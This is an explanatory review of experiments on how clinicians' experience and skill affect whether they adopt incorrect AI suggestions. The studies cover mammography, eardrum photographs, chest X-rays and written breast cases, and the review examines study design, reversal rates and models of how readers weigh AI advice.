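# How reviewer expertise changes susceptibility to incorrect AI advice

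## What the studies measure

Many professionals now make decisions with a suggestion from an artificial intelligence (AI) system in front of them. A radiologist may see a proposed grade beside a mammogram, and a family doctor may see a percentage next to each possible diagnosis for a photograph of a child's eardrum. The professional is responsible for the decision, and hospitals rely on them to catch the system's mistakes. Susceptibility to incorrect AI advice is the extent to which they adopt those mistakes instead. Most of the research that compares novices with specialists comes from medicine, and most of that uses images, because a panel of specialists can settle beforehand what an image shows. An experimenter can then attach a wrong suggestion and count how many people accept it.

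Several experiments have found that experienced reviewers are less likely than trainees to be misled by incorrect AI advice, which matters when deciding who should check it. The size of the difference varies considerably with how the task was designed and what was measured.

The problem is usually called automation bias, a term that came into medicine from aviation research. It means the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathology staff, separates two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it, and in a commission error, a person accepts something wrong that the system suggested. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, uses the term more narrowly,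 to mean changing one's mind to a less correct answer because of the computer.

Susceptibility is hard to observe directly, so experiments record the answers of readers, the people who examine a case (an image, a slide, a patient record) and give a judgement on it. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. The same reader can make both errors. A reader who always agrees with the AI has total over-reliance and no under-reliance, which is why a count of agreements is not very informative. Questionnaires about trust do not solve this problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

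### Judging first, or seeing the advice from the start

In a reader study, many readers judge the same cases, usually either with and without AI advice or with correct and incorrect advice.

In a judge-first study, the reader answers alone, sees the AI's suggestion, then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found this arrangement in 20 of their 22 experiments. The first answer is valuable because it gives the reader's unaided accuracy, the share of cases a reader gets right without AI advice, on the same cases where the advice is wrong. Comparing the two answers also shows how the reader responds to disagreement. A reader who starts out right when the AI is wrong can keep the answer or abandon it. A reader who starts out wrong when the AI is right can switch to the right answer or keep the wrong one, which is a clear case of under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when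 the reader and the AI agree from the start, their agreement is no evidence of reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that the first answer lets an experimenter calculate the best score anyone could reach by combining the person's judgement with the AI's, and measure how far the real pair fell below it.

Among cases where the reader was initially right and the advice was wrong, the reversal rate is the share in which the reader switched to a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis describe a widely used complementary measure, relative self-reliance, which is the share in which the reader kept the right answer.

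The alternative is to show the advice from the start, next to the image. This is closer to how many clinics would work, but the experimenter never learns what the reader would have thought alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is, with a suggested grade always on view. The suggestions came from a system the researchers had made up, and they were wrong on 12 of the 40 test mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes accuracy as having fallen from the higher figure to the lower. That is a little misleading, because the two figures belong to different mammograms. If the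 12 were harder than the rest, some of the gap would have been there without any advice. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all 60 points, but the study's design gives no way to tell how many it does explain.

The choice of design also changes how people behave. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from a real AI tool. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight had to answer first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered first. After seeing the flags, the answer-first group changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. On findings where specialists rarely dispute the truth,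 accuracy when the AI's flags were wrong was 62% for the group that saw them at once and 66% for the group that answered first. With so few readers the four-point difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the other results. A judge-first study probably understates how far people would defer in a clinic that shows the advice straight away.

Researchers who want both lifelike readings and a baseline can collect the unaided answers separately, though this has drawbacks. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed a chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists that used three designs. Some radiologists read one set of patients alone and a different set with AI, so their aided and unaided readings of the same patient could not be compared. Others read the same patients both ways in separate sessions. A third group got the AI on a second look at the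 same cases, which mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of looking twice. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and assisted readings so that memories would fade. However, people are not perfectly consistent, so some answers would have changed over two weeks even without advice.

These measures all assume that the correct answer is known. In the dog X-ray study, the correct answer was the view of at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed with one another only weakly, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. Some of what a study counts as over-reliance in such cases may be a defensible reading that differed from the panel's.

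### Three meanings of expertise

The word "expert" has at least three meanings in this literature. Seniority is years in practice or professional rank. Task expertise is specialist training in the particular kind of judgement, such as a radiologist's training in reading chest X-rays. Measured skill is how accurately the reader does the task on a test without AI. A family doctor near retirement has more seniority than a third-year radiology resident but less task expertise in reading chest X-rays. Their seniority and training don't establish how accurately either would read X-rays on a test.

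Most studies use whichever measure of expertise is easiest to collect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Thirty-four of them looked at expertise, typically sorting people by years of experience or level of training. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Some of this variation is probably because studies define expertise differently, for example by years of experience or by specialty. The wider literature on reliance is less useful than its size suggests, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople.

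Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors and asked them to classify each ear as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind the eardrum. Unaided, the students got 64% right, doctors with up to five years of work experience 61%, and doctors with eleven years or more 69%. Only the difference between the two groups of doctors was statistically significant.

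Measured skill is the most direct of the three, but it can mislead when the same unaided session serves as both the test of skill and the baseline for improvement. Suppose a radiologist who normally gets seven cases in ten right gets five in a bad session, then seven with AI. The radiologist will wrongly appear to be unskilled and to have benefited greatly from the AI. Across a few hundred people, chance alone can make it look as though the least skilled benefit most. Martin's remedy is to judge each radiologist's skill on a given patient from that radiologist's unaided readings of all the other patients.

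### From answers to percentages

A reader's overall score with AI is an average over two kinds of case:

final accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × r

A reader's overall accuracy with AI advice is qa + (1 − q)r, where q is the share of cases on which the advice is correct, a is the reader's accuracy on those cases, and r, the wrong-advice accuracy, is the reader's accuracy on the rest. In the eardrum study, the researchers invented the advice and made it correct on 18 of the 21 images, so q was 86%. Readers got 83% of those images right and 25% of the other three, which gives the 75% that Hedman and colleagues report overall. The same readers had scored 64% without advice, so their average rose by 11 points, but their accuracy on the three images with wrong advice fell from 41% to 25%.

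When the AI is usually right, r has little effect on average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and two readers do equally well when it is right. If one catches 20% of its errors and the other 45%, their overall accuracy differs by little more than one percentage point. A trial that reports only overall accuracy can therefore reveal almost nothing about who catches mistakes, which is the main reason experimenters plant so many of them. Twelve of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues used simulated AI, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Sánchez notes that the mammography experiment used a made-up system with an error rate far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient could come to harm. Its r is informative about susceptibility, but its overall accuracy should not be generalized to hospitals. Even r may not generalize, since people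 who see an error in every third or fourth case have more reason to be suspicious than people who see one a week.

A low wrong-advice accuracy can reflect lack of skill as well as deference, and only the reader's unaided answers can separate the two. If the AI is wrong on 20 cases, a reader might get 12 of them right alone but only 7 after seeing the advice, changing 5 right answers to wrong ones and correcting none. The wrong-advice accuracy is then 7 in 20, or 35%, but the advice caused only 5 of the 13 errors. The reversal rate is 5 in 12, or 42%. A weaker reader who would get only 7 right alone and ignores the advice also has a wrong-advice accuracy of 35%, but a reversal rate of zero.

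The eardrum data separate correct answers that readers abandoned from answers that were already wrong. The 259 readers made 777 judgements under wrong advice. They had been right on 322 of these when unaided, and they abandoned 174 of the 322, a reversal rate of 54%. The other 411 of their 585 errors were on cases they had already got wrong. With three diagnoses to choose from, some readers may have moved from one wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer, but these counts don't capture such changes. In another 44 cases, readers went from wrong to right despite the wrong advice. Second answers vary on their own, so some of the 174 reversals may also be due to this variation.

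Automation bias rates depend on which readings are in the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7%, compared with 54% in the eardrum study. Their 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and in 38 instances a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold but moved to the wrong side after an incorrect AI estimate. They divided the 38 by all 560 assisted readings, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was initially wrong. The same calculation for the eardrum study, with 174 reversals in 5,439 assisted readings, gives about 3%.

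Hedman and colleagues also report results for the three wrong-advice images by reviewer experience. The last column below shows the net loss in correct answers as a share of those each group got right alone. It is a rough substitute for the reversal rate, which they do not report by group.

| Experience | Readers | Right, unaided | Right, after wrong advice | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 51% |
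| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 36% |

The most senior doctors outscored the students by 19 points when given wrong advice. They had led by 21 points on the same images before seeing any advice, so nearly all of their advantage came from skill at reading eardrums. After the wrong advice, the senior doctors lost about a third of their correct answers, while the students lost half. But doctors with six to ten years of practice kept just as large a share as the most senior doctors, and three images are too few to rank the groups reliably.

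## How a reader weighs AI advice against their own judgement

To catch a wrong suggestion, a reader has to form their own judgement, notice that the advice conflicts with the evidence, and decide to override it. Expertise can affect each of these steps, and it does not always help the reader.

### From first impression to override

Training most obviously affects a reader's first judgement, since a reader with no view of the case has nothing to weigh the advice against. Advice that arrives early can cut this judgement short. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Participants with access to AI advice almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong, and they made more mistakes while feeling more confident. Rewarding accuracy restored only part of their caution. If clinicians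 behave the same way, trainees are probably most at risk, because they face the most cases where "I don't know" is the right answer.

To notice a conflict with AI advice, a reader needs more than an answer of their own. A specialist who sees the word "malignant" beside a smooth, sharply outlined breast mass knows which signs of cancer should be there and can see that they are missing. A novice with a vaguer idea of cancer may search the image again and find something that seems to fit. If the reader has already made the same mistake as the AI, there is no disagreement to notice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) links noticing a conflict to metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell when one's own judgement, or an outside source, is likely to be wrong. Psychologists test it by checking whether people are more confident in their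 correct answers.

A reader may notice that the AI's advice conflicts with their own judgement and still defer to it because they trust the system, are tired or worry about ignoring a warning. Willingness to override varies widely even among specialists who use the same tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of these findings, while others accepted nearly all. The overall decline could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the tool or that they had stopped checking it so carefully, and rejection rates alone are not enough to tell which.

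### What a disagreement is worth

Whether a reader should override depends partly on how accurate each side is. Take a yes/no question, a reader who is right with probability p and an AI that is right with probability q. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one has no bearing on whether the other is mistaken about the same case. When they disagree about a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the reader wrong with probability q(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − q). So, given a disagreement:

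chance that the AI is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent of the reader's. When the two disagree, the probability that the AI is right is about 73% if the reader is a novice who is right 60% of the time, and 31% if the reader is an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Reader's unaided accuracy | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
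|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 86% | 93% |
| 75% | 57% | 75% | 86% |
| 90% | 31% | 50% | 68% |

A reader who knows only their own overall accuracy and the AI's does best to side with whichever is more accurate. The novice, who is right 60% of the time, would therefore always defer to the AI, which is right 80% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, this raises the novice's score from 600 to 800, but the novice also adopts all 200 of the AI's errors, including 120 on cases they would have got right alone. The reversal rate is 100%, and a reader study would record total over-reliance, even though the novice reasoned well. High susceptibility to wrong advice therefore does not prove carelessness or blind trust.

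An expert can also be less accurate than the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it on 140 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right on 95 of those and the expert on 45. An expert who always overrides the AI gets 900 cases right, while one who always defers gets 950 right but catches none of the AI's errors. A hospital that employs the expert to catch those errors wants the expert to recognise the 45 cases, which neither policy requires.

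Campagner and colleagues proved that when the AI is more accurate than the reader, and the reader changes nothing when the two agree, the pair beats the AI alone only if more than half of the reader's overrides are correct. To beat the AI alone, an expert who correctly overrides it on 36 of the 45 cases it gets wrong can wrongly override it on at most 35 of the 95 it gets right.

Campagner and colleagues studied seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians answered first and then saw AI advice. In the four sets where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, fewer than half of the overrides were correct, and the clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate, between 59% and 83% of overrides were correct, and the clinicians with AI did better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance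 trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation. In the set on knee scans, radiologists who saw wrong advice kept 202 of the 223 answers they had got right, so the AI had hardly discouraged them from disagreeing. But when the advice was right, they also kept 238 of the 284 answers they had got wrong. They usually kept their answers whether the advice was right or wrong, which works poorly when the AI is more accurate.

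Other data also suggest that people are poor at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with 1,229 people, including dermatologists, endoscopists and many laypeople. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong and their own answer was correct, they still gave way about 20% of the time, only 14 percentage points less often. The paper distinguishes this ability to discriminate from a person's general readiness to accept advice, and found no systematic difference in either between people with high and low unaided accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that novices who defer have usually considered whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are, even where deferring is the right choice.

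Whether to follow AI advice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as well as on how likely the advice is to be right. A radiologist who thinks a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm should order a follow-up whenever the probability of the finding exceeds one third. This radiologist may therefore sensibly order a follow-up after an AI warning that is probably wrong, or despite an AI reassurance that is probably right.

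### When errors cluster on hard cases

The formula uses each side's average accuracy, but a reader decides one case at a time. An expert who is right 90% of the time overall may be nearly certain about one image and guessing about the next. The ideal rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) is to follow the human when the human's chance of being right on a particular case exceeds the AI's confidence in its answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, similarly argues that a person should weigh an AI's verdict together with all their other evidence rather than let it replace that evidence.

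Cases that are hard for AI also tend to be hard for people, which undermines the assumption that their errors are independent. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, showed dermatologists skin images that several AI models had all misclassified, along with a control group of images. On the misclassified images, the dermatologists' accuracy fell sharply and they agreed with one another much less. Poor image quality explained part of this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites similar evidence from breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

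In the colorectal data of Campagner and colleagues, 21 endoscopists judged video clips with a real AI tool. Unaided, they were wrong 23% of the time, and the AI was wrong 27% of the time. Both were wrong on 13% of judgements, compared with the 6% or so expected if their errors were independent. In a much smaller set on spinal X-rays, shared errors were no more common than expected by chance, so the overlap in errors varies by task. Outside medicine, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fabricated legal evidence, found a weak tendency for people and AI models to be right on the same images, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.34. The models' correlations with one another were far higher, from 0.66 to 0.84. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model on a different task, but each side was right on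 more than 12% of items that the other got wrong.

Overlap changes the value of a disagreement. If c is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then:

chance that the AI is right = (1 − p − c) / [(1 − p − c) + (1 − q − c)]

If the 90% expert and the 95% AI make errors independently, both are wrong on 5 cases in 1,000. If they are instead both wrong on 30, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree rises from 68% to 78%, so the expert has less reason to override it. The expert is also less useful as a check, because they would make 30 of the AI's 50 errors too, and no disagreement would draw attention to those cases.

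### Radiologists with AI predictions and patient histories

A clinician often knows things that the AI does not, such as a persistent cough or a laboratory result, and this information can justify an override even when the AI reads images better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how useful this information is and how well radiologists combine it with AI predictions. They first released the study in July 2023, and the version described here is from August 2026.

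The 227 radiologists were the same ones whose data Martin analysed. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. They saw the X-rays alone, with predictions from the AI model CheXpert, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, uses only the image. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Before starting, the radiologists studied fifty example cases with the AI's output and had to answer questions about it correctly.

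Agarwal and colleagues took the correct answer to be the average of the probabilities given by five chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the patient's history. By that standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, not significantly closer to the specialists' answer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%, though this may slightly overstate its benefit because the specialists had also seen the history.

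The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI predictions improved radiologists' performance when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened it when CheXpert was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there. Someone who combines evidence correctly should never expect to do worse with more of it, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions badly.

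To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared their probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner. In simplified form, their model is:

log of final odds = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. The weight a reader gives this evidence is b, and the weight they give their own judgement is d. An ideal reasoner sets both to 1 and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI far less weight than their own reading. Suppose a radiologist alone would put the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the finding is present. If the prediction were independent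 of what the radiologist already knew, an ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only about 30%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. A prediction of 30% may be above the usual rate of a finding, so on its own it is mild evidence that the finding is present. But a radiologist who has already taken a suspicious shadow into account might do better to lower their estimate, because a real finding that looked like that would usually have received a higher score. When CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. On 22.5% of readings, assuming independence implied an update in the wrong direction,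 and on those readings the AI's predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

Underweighting alone cannot explain that harm, because someone who moves too little towards good evidence still moves the right way. Agarwal and colleagues fitted models with and without the mistaken assumption of independence, and only the model that included it reproduced the losses. Giving the AI too little weight protects a radiologist from its errors but also loses much of the benefit of its correct advice. Treating the AI as independent does not protect against its errors. If a misleading shadow has led both to the same wrong answer, the radiologist will tend to take the AI's agreement as a second opinion and become surer of that answer.

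Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. They caution that this may not hold for generative AI. The weights also come from radiologists who were new to a 2019 system, and the hospital data on pulmonary embolism suggest that radiologists' willingness to accept AI findings can change greatly within two years.

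### Thinking oneself an expert

To apply the formula, a reader has to estimate p, their own accuracy. The estimate is good if the reader is well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. In his analysis of the chest X-ray experiment, Martin found that, among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, the better calibrated gained more from AI. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with about half a percentage point more improvement, roughly the average gain of the whole group. Two other measures of calibration showed weaker links that could have been chance, so the evidence is only suggestive. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained.

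People may be able to improve their calibration. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who were helped to calibrate their self-confidence more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's, which were 75% accurate. Participants without this help did not beat the AI. But working with AI may also make self-assessment worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which scores rose by about three points with AI help, while participants overestimated their scores by about four.

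If readers act on the accuracy they believe they have, perceived expertise should predict deference better than skill does. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their main interest was AI abstention, in which a system withholds advice on some cases. They analysed 455 online participants who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. The AI always gave advice to about half of the participants, and withheld it from the rest on two decisions midway through. On the last two decisions, it advised everyone to pick an option different from their own, and the researchers counted how many switched.

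Participants rated their own financial skills beforehand, and the researchers treated the top 30% as perceived experts. Among those who always received advice, the perceived experts switched 38.2% of the time and everyone else 73.4%. Their actual skill hardly justified this gap. On the first two decisions, before seeing advice, perceived experts chose a good option 79% of the time, against 75% for the whole sample, but their average confidence was 75 out of 100, against 61.

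Abstention narrowed the gap, with perceived experts who had experienced it switching 53.3% of the time and the others 68.1%. Its effect was significantly more positive for perceived experts than for the others, though the fall among the others was small enough to be chance. When their first choice was poor, perceived experts accepted advice at similar rates early on, 61% with abstention and 57% without, but later the rates were 67% and 41%. Abstention therefore seems to have preserved their openness to advice without raising it much. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because a confident person has to reconcile each piece of advice with their own opinion. Perceived experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

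They also replaced self-rated skill with participants' actual accuracy, and found that accuracy did not predict how people responded to abstention. They conclude that people's belief in their competence, rather than their actual competence, matters here. The test is weak because it measured accuracy on at most six questions, too few to rank people reliably. The final advice was also always sound, so the experiment measured willingness to switch and could not show whether people who considered themselves skilled would have been any better at rejecting bad advice. Most medical studies do include wrong advice, but they usually compare trainees with specialists, who are likely to differ in both skill and confidence.

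## Less experienced readers in breast imaging and radiography

### Mammogram grades from novices and specialists

Sánchez regards the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among the studies he reviewed. Of its 27 radiologists, 11 were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced. They first graded ten mammograms with a made-up AI system whose suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it. They then graded 40 more, and the system's suggestions were wrong for 12 of them.

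| Group | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups scored almost the same, even though the very experienced readers had spent years grading mammograms and the inexperienced ones only months. The most likely explanation is that the inexperienced readers often copied the AI's grade, which hurt their scores only when the grade was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading at two.

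The effect of experience was clearest when the suggested grade was too high. For these suggestions, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. A grade that is too high can send a healthy woman for extra imaging or a biopsy, while one that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that experience protects against false alarms than that it protects against false reassurance.

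Accounts of the study differ on what "very experienced" means. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, puts the group's average at more than 15 years. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a radiology news article, gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years for the three groups. Diagnostic Imaging gives 5 months, 13 months and 129.6 months (just under 11 years). Both sets of figures are probably right, with the longer ones counting all time in radiology and the shorter ones only time spent reading mammograms. The shorter figures are slightly uncertain, because *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023) describes the inexperienced group as having zero to two months.

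The middle group had been in radiology almost twice as long as the inexperienced group but had only about eight months more practice with mammograms. It did only five points better when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The very experienced readers, with nearly 11 years of mammography, did 21 points better than the middle group. This fits the idea that task expertise protects readers more than seniority does, but the two rose together across the three groups, so their effects cannot be separated in this study.

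The very experienced group had five readers, a small sample for a claim about specialists. If each reader's score counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong is about 34% to 57% for the very experienced group, 17% to 33% for the middle group, and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group. Chance differences between readers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the most and least experienced groups. However, these intervals don't account for the choice of images, and every figure for wrong suggestions comes from the same 12 mammograms.

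A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledged according to Diagnostic Imaging, is that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The study therefore gives each group's accuracy when the AI advice was wrong, but not a reversal rate. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", his label for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

A later experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and later with AI advice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In 30% of cases, the researchers shifted the AI's grade by one category, a small enough change to remain plausible. When readers saw the advice before deciding, the least experienced followed the shifted grade 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. When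 they had to grade the mammogram before seeing the advice, the rates were 38.3% and 28.3%.

The groups rank in the same order as in the earlier experiment, but the gap between novices and specialists is smaller. There were only two readers at each level of experience, and 41.7% and 30.0% correspond to 25 and 18 of 60 readings, so one unusually trusting junior could have produced the entire difference.

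### Residents judging written breast cases

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of the mammography experiment by giving both correct and incorrect advice on the same cases. They recruited 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

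The residents read written case descriptions without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 language model, generated 15 fictional cases (five benign, five intermediate and five malignant), which two breast radiologists checked and edited. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that agreed with the radiologists' view and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case, gave it a BI-RADS grade and recommended annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or a biopsy.

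| Residents | Grade correct, right advice | Grade correct, wrong advice | Management correct, right advice | Management correct, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 57.3% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 88.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early residents' recommendations were most dangerous on the malignant cases, where they chose the correct management in 23 of 25 judgements with correct advice but 12 of 25 with a falsely low risk estimate. The advanced residents chose correctly in 22 of 25 judgements with correct advice and 24 of 25 with the falsely low estimate. They also seem to have recognised bad advice more readily. On a scale from one to five, their median confidence in the AI's wrong estimates was one, compared with three for the early residents.

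Dusunceli Atman and colleagues summarise the difference as an odds ratio of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3), so the odds of an advanced resident adopting the AI's wrong suggestion were about one eleventh of an early resident's. Under wrong advice, early residents chose the wrong management 55% of the time and advanced residents 11%, a fivefold difference that is less dramatic than the odds ratio suggests.

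The odds ratio also overstates how much of the difference is due to deference. The researchers counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Nobody judged the cases without AI, so a first-year resident counted as biased even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Many probably would have, since even with correct advice the early residents graded only 57.3% of cases correctly, about 31 percentage points lower than the advanced residents. On malignant cases they got 11 of 25 grades right, although they recommended the correct management 23 times.

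That last mismatch may also reflect deference, since a resident who recommends a biopsy without grading the case as suspicious may have taken the recommendation from the AI. When the advice was wrong but residents still gave the correct grade, 19.4% of their management choices followed the AI's mistake. The grade largely determines management in ordinary practice, so these residents had done the difficult part and then disregarded their own conclusion. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees were relying on the AI for reassurance, but they did not test this.

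The advanced residents were nearly immune to wrong suggestions, yet radiologists with far more experience graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly in the mammography experiment when the suggestion was wrong. The difference between the tasks explains this better than the difference between the readers. A written case describes what the breast looks like, so a resident who has learned the grading rules can apply them and see that an 80% risk does not fit a smooth, harmless-looking lump. On a real mammogram, the reader must first find the abnormality and judge its shape, and a suggestion can influence both steps. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were also far from correct, whereas real AI errors tend to occur on cases that people also find difficult.

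The study has other limitations. The same two radiologists approved the cases and decided the correct answers, and because the patients were fictional, there were no biopsy results to check those answers against. Residents answered on an unsupervised online form and could have looked things up. The advanced residents all had both more years of training and a completed breast rotation, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

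### Cancers that the AI does not flag

Advanced residents resisted false reassurance when someone had already described the tumour to them, but experienced readers who had to find tumours themselves did much worse in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 examinations that it wrongly flagged.

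Without the AI, the readers had a median sensitivity of 71% on the cancers it missed, meaning the share they detected. With the AI, which marked nothing there, this fell to 39%. On the examinations that the AI wrongly flagged, their specificity, the share they correctly judged to be free of cancer, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. When reading the missed cancers, they also made slightly fewer fixations per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

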